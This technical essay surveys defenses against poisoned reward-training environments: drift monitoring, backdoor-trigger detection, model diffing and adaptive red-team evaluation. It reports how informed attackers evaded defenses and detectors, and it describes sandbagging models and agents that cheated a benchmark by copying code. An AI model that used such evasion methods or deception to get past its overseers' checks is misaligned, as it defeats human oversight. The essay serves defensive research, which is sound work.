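A minimal diff can leave out a safety check that the program needs. Suppose a 50-token function has a one-token bug and no input check, but the tests cover only the bug. Under Zhu and colleagues' reward, a repair that changes only the faulty token earns 0.1. A repair that also adds a 25-token input check earns about −0.23, which is less than a failed repair earns.

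Models often add such checks. Zhu and colleagues examined 530 repairs, written by five leading models, that passed their tests but changed far more than necessary. Of these, 64.2 percent added broad validation, checks or fallbacks. These additions were nearly always unnecessary in their benchmark, because each function was correct before the researchers inserted a bug. Real code may need some of these checks. Before rewarding small edits, a developer should therefore add tests that fail when a required check is missing.

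Even a larger edit isn't necessarily safer, as the misplaced checks in Shen and colleagues' security repairs showed.

A restating model can repeat a weakness. If a payments function pastes a customer's name into a database query, and the second model is told to preserve the function's behavior, it may well keep the pasted name. A plain-language plan would leave the second model free to write a safe query, but the model might make the same mistake independently, as agent frameworks running on the same model often did in Bai and colleagues' tests. Restating with a different model might help, but the developer still has to check the new version for weaknesses.

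Some tasks, such as writing a short story or designing a website, are valuable because they leave choices open. Removing choices from the personal stories in *Voice Under Revision* would remove what made them personal. For the website, a developer could specify which libraries the page loads and which outside servers it contacts, and leave the wording, layout and images to the model. But a model with a planted preference for a brand could still favor that brand in the wording.

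## Watching unrewarded features during training

A developer can't control every choice a model makes, but can track the choices left open. In the payments example, the graders ignore which library a function imports, so the share of functions that import each library is an unrewarded feature. Others include the functions a program calls, its error handling, its comment style, its length and any phrases it repeats. The developer has the model answer a fixed set of prompts before training and again at regular checkpoints (saved copies of the model), and records how often each feature appears. OpenAI tracked its creature words in much this way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reward training, schedules a related check every 25 to 50 steps to measure overall drift on neutral prompts.

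Comparing a checkpoint with the starting model shows what has changed. To find out whether one supplier's environments caused the change, the developer also needs a second run that starts from the same model but leaves those environments out. If the import becomes equally common in both runs, something else caused the increase.

How a feature is defined can determine whether a monitor detects a problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026) followed a 375-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the agent got stuck in a loop in 12.9 percent of attempts, and 61.8 percent of the consecutive turns in those loops repeated the previous commands exactly. After training, only 0.3 percent of consecutive turns in loops were exact repeats, but 11.6 percent of attempts still contained a loop. A monitor that counted only exact repeats would have shown looping as nearly gone.

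### How many outputs a comparison takes

Suppose the import's true frequency is f₀ before training and f₁ at a checkpoint. The number of outputs the developer needs from each of the two models is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (f₀(1 − f₀) + f₁(1 − f₁)) / (f₁ − f₀)²,

where z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate the developer accepts and z₂ on the desired chance of noticing a real change (the power). For a 5 percent false-alarm rate, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.84. A rise from 1 to 2 percent then takes about 2,300 outputs per checkpoint, and as many from the starting model.

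A developer who monitored 10,000 features this way would get about 500 false alarms at every checkpoint, even if nothing had changed. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by the number of features, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at a checkpoint at 5 percent or less. This raises z₁ to about 4.57 and the number of outputs to about 8,600, which is less than four times the number needed to monitor one feature.

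| Change in frequency | Outputs needed, one feature | Outputs needed, 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 140 | 510 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 8,600 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 87,500 |
| 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 | 607,000 |

The second row is practical for large training runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run with more than 100 million rollouts. Testing 200 checkpoints with 8,600 outputs each would add 1.7 million, or less than 2 percent. The prompts have to suit the feature, though. If the library is relevant to only one prompt in ten, a rise from 1 to 2 percent on those prompts is a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent overall, which takes ten times as many outputs to detect.

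For features that are quantities, such as length, *You've Changed* (2025) uses a test that compares whole distributions, so it can detect a change in spread even if the average stays the same.

Sampling more outputs from two runs can't show whether the suspect environments caused a difference between them, because two clean runs also differ by chance. Suppose the developer has 19 clean runs and one suspect run that is harmless. The suspect run has a one-in-20 chance of showing the highest rate of any given feature, so it would come first on about 500 of 10,000 features. Most developers couldn't pay for 19 full runs of a large model, but they could run shorter comparisons from a shared checkpoint to test only the features that monitoring had already flagged.

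### Triggers missing from the test prompts

None of these sample sizes helps detect a backdoor if the test prompts don't contain its trigger. If the poisoned model behaves exactly like a clean model when the trigger is absent, their test outputs follow the same distribution. Any test will then flag the poisoned model only as often as it wrongly flags a clean one, however many outputs the developer collects.

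Including the trigger in the test prompts by luck helps only a little. If one prompt in a thousand contains it, and training raises the behavior on those prompts from 1 to 100 percent, the overall rate rises to about 1.1 percent (last row of the table).

The training rollouts are a better place to look, because a poison that works through prompts, like Guo and colleagues', has to show the model its trigger during training. A developer can count features in the rollouts separately for each supplier, and compare early and later attempts at the same task. This won't expose a backdoor already in the base model if its trigger never comes up during training.

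Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found an accidental trigger that standard tests leave out. They studied OLMo 2, an open model, before and after a stage of preference training. The later model still refused plainly worded harmful requests, but it complied about 7 percent of the time when one ended with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Some of the training pairs marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal.

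Xiao and Aranguri found this behavior without looking for it. They took a random sample of real users' prompts, measured how the model's internal activity differed between its old and new answers, and grouped prompts whose changes resembled the same training pairs. One group contained the harmful answers, and others contained bold headings and longer replies to greetings. To confirm the cause, they retrained the model after changing 30,000 of the 378,341 training pairs. Removing those pairs cut the harmful answers by 63 percent, and swapping their labels cut them by 78 percent.

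### Finding changes without a list of features

A classifier can detect differences that nobody has named. The developer trains it on outputs labeled by whether the old or new model produced them, then tests it on outputs it hasn't seen. If the two models are identical, it will be right about half the time. A mild preference raises that figure only slightly. For example, if a library's share goes from 5 to 15 percent and nothing else changes, no classifier can be right more than 55 percent of the time, because most programs from either model don't use the library.

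In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied a classifier to real GRPO training. They trained Qwen3-235B to play the board game Diplomacy in two runs, one of which improved while the other stalled. From step 6, the classifier could tell the runs apart at least 80 percent of the time when given one rollout from each, but their rewards didn't diverge until step 9. Nearly all the signal came from one feature, the correct use of a tool that ends a phase of the game. The experiment had only two runs, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

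The classifier's features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, which often match recognizable concepts. The researchers had a different model read the rollouts and recorded which of its 262,000 features became more or less common during training. The model being trained received a reward of 0.02 for each message to another player, and it learned to send duplicates. The features revealed that it also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A keyword search confirmed both habits.

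Language models can also describe in words how two sets of texts differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) defined the task as finding a statement, such as "is military-related", that is true of one set more often than the other. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method of this kind with one based on a sparse autoencoder. Two models answered the same 1,000 real user prompts, each method proposed differences between their answers, and a language model checked the proposals on 500 new prompts.

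Both methods detected that one model had learned to give risky financial advice, although the behavior appeared in only 3.4 percent of the new comparisons. Neither detected that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because its outputs on the test prompts never expressed this assumption.

A description can also be persuasive but wrong. Yan, Yu and colleagues tested their descriptions by asking language models which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without a description as a hint. The hint significantly improved the models' guesses for 26 of 29 descriptions based on groups of autoencoder features, 9 of 20 based on single features, and 3 of 14 that a language model had written from summaries of the games. Yet three experts rated this last kind the most helpful. In a separate test with 32 people, some descriptions made the participants' guesses worse.

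*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool meant to reduce how much a person must read to judge agents' behavior. It summarizes each action an agent takes, places similar actions near each other on a map, and highlights areas where one group of rollouts is unusually dense. In three tests on benchmark runs, a reviewer who followed the tool's suggested order reached the first confirmed case of cheating within four actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 for random sampling. In one newly discovered exploit, agents on the benchmark Commit0 copied the original code from the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed this, the model MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50 to 18.8 percent.

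These comparisons were between models or sets of tasks, but a developer could compare one supplier's rollouts with all the others in the same way. In one of the tests, the copying formed a visible cluster even though it made up 2 percent of actions, but an import that looked like every other import might not form one.

### Comparing models from the inside

A developer who has the model's weights can often read its probabilities directly instead of sampling. If a half-written program stops where a library's name would come, a single calculation gives the probability of that name and can show a rise from 1 to 2 percent. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares all the token probabilities of two models and reports that small shifts, even on unrelated text, can reveal what a model learned.

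Exaggerating the shifts makes rare behavior easier to see. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) extends the difference between two models' log-probabilities beyond either model to bring back failures that training has suppressed. A developer could extend it in the opposite direction to magnify what training has added, though this would magnify harmless changes too. If an import's probability has risen from 1 to 2 percent and nothing else has changed, three more steps of the same size would bring it to about 14 percent.

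Detection rates at successive checkpoints have been measured mainly in models trained by imitation. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect the kind of broad misbehavior that Betley and colleagues saw after training on insecure code. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its internal activity had moved along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. Their monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 percent) and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0 percent).

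The monitor was less reliable outside the conditions for which Nghiem and colleagues had calibrated it. It missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the weights instead of a small set of added weights. On a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until they recalibrated it. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the bad behavior, so it gave little advance warning. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning or hidden backdoors.

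Narrow training is easier to recognize. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent the differences in internal activity between 33 narrowly trained models and their originals. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent for an agent that could only chat with them. Broad training, the kind that produces ordinary chat models, left little or no trace. The advantage of looking inside a model may also depend on how the behavior got there. *AuditBench* (2026), which has 56 models with hidden behaviors, found that its investigating agent did best with tools that don't look inside the model.

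The agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) could also read the training data. It detected 56.2 percent of the harmful training jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

### Innocent drift

Training is meant to change the model, so most real changes are harmless. Correcting for testing 10,000 features removes alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by ordinary learning. Collecting more outputs makes the problem worse because smaller and smaller changes then trigger alarms.

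Ordinary training can cause large changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the overlap between a model's active internal features before and after reward training fell to about 72 percent. Kempf and colleagues found that the share of answers with a table rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Nghiem and colleagues trained matched pairs of models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same prompts. The harmless training moved one model 72 percent as far as the dangerous training did.

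Some harmless changes look like damage. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), reward training raised an agent's tool errors from 5.9 to 8.8 per attempt. But the trained agent also made more tool calls, and when a language model compared 30 pairs of attempts at the same tasks, it preferred the trained agent's attempt in 25. Other changes reverse later in training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested OLMo-3 for signs of instrumental convergence, the pursuit of things useful for almost any goal, such as resources. At step 200, the model showed such behavior on 22 of 76 tasks where it hadn't before, but by the end of training the overall rate was below its starting level.

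Developers can reduce the alarms by allowing some drift. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that flags only changes larger than a tolerance the developer sets. A tolerance wide enough to ignore new tables could also hide a library's rise from 5 to 15 percent, so it makes sense to set a separate one for each feature. A developer might allow large changes in layout but almost none in which outside code a program loads.

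A person still has to judge what remains, and a language model may not be a safe substitute. When Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading a project's history to find the answer, it classified the behavior as routine, and it identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit. An unfamiliar import is at least as easy to dismiss as harmless, since clean models also have strong library preferences that vary between versions.

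### What an attacker gives up

An attacker who knows about the monitor can make the behavior spread more slowly, appear less often or apply to fewer situations, but each change reduces what the attacker gains.

A developer who compares each checkpoint only with the one before will miss slow growth. If the import's rate rises from 1 to 2 percent over 100 checkpoints, no single step is large enough to notice. Comparing each checkpoint with the starting model measures the total change, so slow growth hides the import only if training ends before that total is large enough to notice.

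A lower frequency is harder to counter. With 8,600 outputs and 10,000 features, a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of setting off the alarm at any one checkpoint, though repeated checks would give the developer more chances. The attacker would get half the extra imports that a rise to 2 percent would bring, but that may still be enough if the model writes millions of programs.

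Restricting the behavior to a rare kind of task, or to a trigger, hides it best from fixed test prompts. But the attacker then benefits only when that task or trigger appears, and may have to supply the trigger.

No published study appears to have measured these drawbacks for a poison in reward training. The closest measurement is from Minder and colleagues, who mixed unrelated text into training documents that taught models false facts. With equal amounts of each, their agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. The smallest Llama model lost its trace with only a tenth as much unrelated text as false-fact text, but it also learned the false facts less well. Two other models lost much less. An attacker who poisons reward training may avoid even that loss, because the developer's own tasks are already mixed in with the poison.

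## Testing defenses against attackers who know them

The judge that Blagoev and colleagues added to shared training blocked their inserted phrase, but their attacker hadn't prepared for a judge. An adaptive evaluation removes this advantage by requiring the defender to fix and disclose every detail of the defense before the attacker designs the attack. If the defender changes anything after seeing the attack, the evaluation has to start again, because no attack has yet been designed against the new version.

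*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. A defense-adaptive attacker knows how the defense works, while an iterative-adaptive attacker queries the defended system repeatedly and improves the attack after each result. Someone who attacks a chatbot can easily do both. A supplier who poisons an environment may wait months for the trained model to appear, so learning from repeated queries is slow. But a supplier who knows the defense can copy it and test the attack on a small open model.

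### What the attacker may know

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and replacing a design takes far longer than replacing a key. The same is true of graders, because employees change jobs, laboratories publish their methods, and a supplier can learn a good deal from which environments a customer sends back. A test against an attacker who doesn't know the grader therefore partly measures how well the developer keeps secrets, and one leak could invalidate the result.

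Kerckhoffs's principle allows for a secret that the developer can replace. Suppose the developer writes 20 extra checks, hides them from suppliers and applies a random three to each payments function. One of the 20 rejects unfamiliar imports. A correct function with the attacker's import then fails 15 percent of the time, while other correct functions always pass, so training tends to discourage the import.

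An attacker who obtained the list would choose a behavior that all 20 checks ignore, so rotating among them would no longer help. The developer would have to write checks for new features. Unlike a cryptographic key, which can be regenerated instantly, each new check takes work to write and covers only what its author thought of. Checks also can't be kept secret where the attacker does some of the grading, as in shared training.

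### Twelve defenses for finished models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful content, and others to stop prompt injections, in which text that the model reads contains hostile instructions. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. The adapted attacks raised most of the rates above 90 percent.

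| Kind of defense | How it works | Result against fitted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 tested) | Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time |
| Training on known attacks (3) | Teaches the model to resist examples | Attacks succeeded 96 to 100% of the time |
| Filters (4) | A separate model screens inputs or outputs | 71% success against one, more than 90% against the others |
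| Secret knowledge (2) | Runs a hidden test on the input or the model's actions | 95% success against one; attacks bypassed the other in every case |

The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient methods use the model's weights to calculate which changes to a text would help the attack most. In reinforcement learning, a second model learns to write attacks. Search methods have a language model vary the most promising attacks over many rounds. People wrote the fourth kind, in an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, search succeeded in 69 percent, and the contestants together succeeded in all of them.

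Attacks fitted to a defense often had much higher success rates than fixed ones. One defense, MetaSecAlign, had let through 2 percent of the attacks in a standard benchmark, but attacks found by search succeeded 96 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues allowed large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether someone could break each defense, rather than how much computing that would take. A developer choosing between imperfect defenses would want to know both.

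The results on filters and secrets are relevant to graders. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks. MELON, a defense that relies on secrecy, runs an agent a second time with a hidden request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the calls probably came from an injected instruction. Attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95 percent with it, so keeping the design secret helped somewhat but still left the defense weak.

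All these attacks targeted finished models, so they are only an analogy for poisoning. An attacker who controls a prompt can try thousands of versions, and the attack doesn't have to survive training, so the success rates don't indicate how often a poison would work. The results are still a reason to distrust low failure rates measured against attacks that weren't adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same pattern in defenses against poisoning and backdoors.

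Some newer defenses have done better. He and colleagues trained agents to resist a wide range of prompt injections. Against these agents, attackers who could make hundreds of attempts per task succeeded in 0 to 10 percent of cases on one benchmark, depending on the model. The developers ran these tests themselves, and other attackers may succeed more often.

He and colleagues also found that a more successful attacker can be less useful for improving a defense. They compared two systems that generate attacks, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against the same small model, PISmith succeeded 69 percent of the time during its training and RL-Hammer 33 percent. But after the model had trained on PISmith's attacks, the strongest of three new attacks still succeeded 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent after training on RL-Hammer's. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, since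 a generator that finds a working trick tends to keep rewording it. A team testing a defense could make the same mistake by finding one weakness many times.

### Backdoor detectors and informed attackers

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes BEAT, a defense that looks for triggers in the prompts sent to a deployed model. It is designed for backdoors that make a model stop refusing harmful requests. The defender picks one harmful request that the model normally refuses, called the probe. BEAT joins each incoming prompt to the probe and compares the model's response with its usual refusal of the probe. If the prompt contains the trigger, the model tends to answer the probe.

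The detection score is the chance that BEAT ranks a random prompt with the trigger as more suspicious than a random prompt without it. Guessing would score 50 percent, and BEAT averaged 99.6 percent. When the attacker knew the probe and used that knowledge to plan the poisoning, the score in one test fell from 99.8 to 42.6 percent.

Yi and colleagues consider this test unrealistic. They argue that the number of possible probes is practically infinite, so the defender can treat the probe as a secret key and change it at random. This is a reasonable use of Kerckhoffs's principle, and writing another harmful request is much easier than inventing another grader. However, their probes came from a public benchmark, and their attacker prepared for only one probe. A better test of their argument would let the attacker prepare for many probes before the defender chose a new one.

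They also tested attackers who knew the method but not the probe. In one case, avoiding detection made the backdoor less effective. Its success rate fell from 60 to 15 percent as the detection score fell from 99.7 to 80 percent. In another, the detection score fell to 47 percent, then recovered to 96 percent after they changed a setting. They don't report a test against an attacker who knew the new setting.

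In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searches for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted original model's weights from the suspect model's weights, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary training also affects some tokens strongly, so the method compares each measurement with the same measurement on clean models trained from the same original. It then reports the token that stands out most.

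Khilar committed to the formula in writing before creating the triggers for the main test. The method correctly named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Khilar then tested it against attackers who knew about it. The method still worked on 12 of 14 models from one attacker and 10 of 12 from another. It failed on all 16 models from a third, and on both triggers tested from a fourth, however strongly that attacker applied the evasion.

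The fourth attacker knew the exact formula, and its backdoor worked every time without changing accuracy on ordinary questions. The weights still contained traces of the trigger, and a list of ten candidate triggers would have included the real one for every model from this attacker. But Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms such a list would cause. The models were also small, with at most half a billion parameters, and learned a single artificial task by imitation.

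Khilar discarded several rules for choosing which weights to examine because they relied on the size of the changes in the suspect model, which an attacker can control. Monitoring only the features that change most in a suspect training run could have a similar weakness, since an attacker could cause large, harmless changes in other features.

Huang and colleagues ran the adaptive test closest to a poisoned environment. Their attacker supplies both the tasks and the reward function for GRPO training. Their defense, Bait, mixes openly harmful responses with the model's own and scores them all with the attacker's reward function. If the added responses get a higher average reward, Bait reverses the rewards so that training discourages harmful answers.

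An attacker who knew about Bait tried to recognize the planted responses but often mistook the model's own responses for planted ones. The share of harmful cases that Bait missed rose to at most about 30 percent. Encouragingly, the attacker's mistakes also disrupted the harmful training, so the attacker couldn't evade the defense without weakening the attack. But a developer who suspected that the reward included a bonus for importing a certain library would have to guess which library to use in the planted responses.

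### A fair test for poisoned environments

A fair test could be run as an auditing game, in which one team hides a problem and another looks for it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one about models that conceal their abilities. A red team trained two such models and three harmless ones, and could give any of them odd habits as distractions. A blue team then had 160 working hours to tell the two kinds apart, while a referee enforced the rules. The blue team was right about only one model and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it was right about two.

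For poisoned environments, the red team would act as a supplier and the blue team as the developer. The blue team would first give the red team a full description of its defense, including the grading code, the weight of the drift penalty and the features it monitors. If part of the defense is secret, the teams should run the test with and without disclosing that part. The difference in results would measure how much the defense depends on secrecy.

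The red team could supply 1, 5 and 20 percent of the environments in separate runs. The lowest share matters because Guo and colleagues needed only a small amount of poisoned data to plant their backdoor. The results should include both the number and the share of poisoned environments. The red team could change anything in its own environments but could not change the developer's graders.

The red team would choose the side behaviors and record them with the referee before training. If the blue team knew to look for an unfamiliar import, it could search for one, and the test would provide little evidence about behaviors nobody expects. The red team should include several kinds of behavior, such as a preferred library, an outdated setting and a phrase that appears only on a trigger. Harmless behaviors would be enough, because the question is whether training instills them.

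Some runs must be clean, and the blue team shouldn't know which. Otherwise a defense that flagged everything would get a perfect score. A few clean runs should also contain harmless quirks, such as tasks by an author who always uses the same date library.

To measure any harm to ordinary learning, the teams should train on clean environments with and without the defense and compare how well the models solve new tasks. They also need poisoned runs without the defense, to check that the poison works and that the defense helps. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that poisoned models that predict numbers were sometimes less accurate with a defense than without one.

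One run per condition isn't enough. If a defense stops the poison in five runs out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10 percent takes 29 runs in a row without a failure. By the same calculation, Khilar's 14 successes out of 14 are consistent with a method that works 81 percent of the time, and those 14 models had only six different triggers. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models, including five from a trial game, are too few for any statistical guarantee. To do enough runs, testers would probably have to use small models, or short runs that start from a shared checkpoint with different random seeds. Results from these may not hold for the largest models.

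The referee should measure success by comparing how often the side behavior appears in poisoned and clean runs. A person should check a sample of the cases. Nasr and colleagues verified all their successful attacks by hand because automatic raters can be fooled.

The test report should also state how many environments, rehearsal runs and working hours the attacker used, and anything the attacker gave up to avoid detection. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that making poisoned data harder to detect weakens each piece, so the attacker needs more of it. Needing more data might make an attack impractical for someone who contributes single tasks but not for a large supplier.

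A report that an attack failed is informative only if it gives the attacker's budget. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes an automated attack that failed in all 50 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all 50 against GPT-5.4. The attack had a spending limit of $25 and five tries for each combination of task and attack template. The paper claims only that the cheapest and most accessible attacker of this kind found no successful attack within those limits.

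### What each defense costs an attacker

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive test of a reward-training poison that leaves every solution correct, so the last column of this table gives the nearest adaptive test of each defense. Most of the third column is inferred from how the defenses work, because few experiments have measured what attackers lose.

| Defense | What it stops | What an informed attacker must give up | Nearest published adaptive test |
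|---|---|---|---|
| More graders that must agree | Many wrong solutions, and a hidden bonus from one grader | Any behavior that a grader penalizes | None |
| Static analyzers | Weaknesses that match a rule | The common forms of those weaknesses | CODEBREAKER, which got past analyzers when models learned by imitation |
| KL penalty | The effect of small bonuses, if rewards are unscaled and the reference model is clean | Large changes in behavior that earn little extra reward | None |
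| Fewer choices | Behaviors that need a forbidden library or form | Those behaviors, though not the choices that remain | None |
| Monitoring | Nothing directly, but it reveals changes in tracked features | Frequency, or use outside rare tasks and triggers | Khilar, on small models that learned by imitation |
| Judge model | Extras that the judge recognizes as irrelevant or harmful | Conspicuous additions | Nasr and colleagues, on filters for finished models |
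| Probes of a supplier's grader | Learning from rewards for openly harmful answers | Part of the training signal | Huang and colleagues, in reward training |
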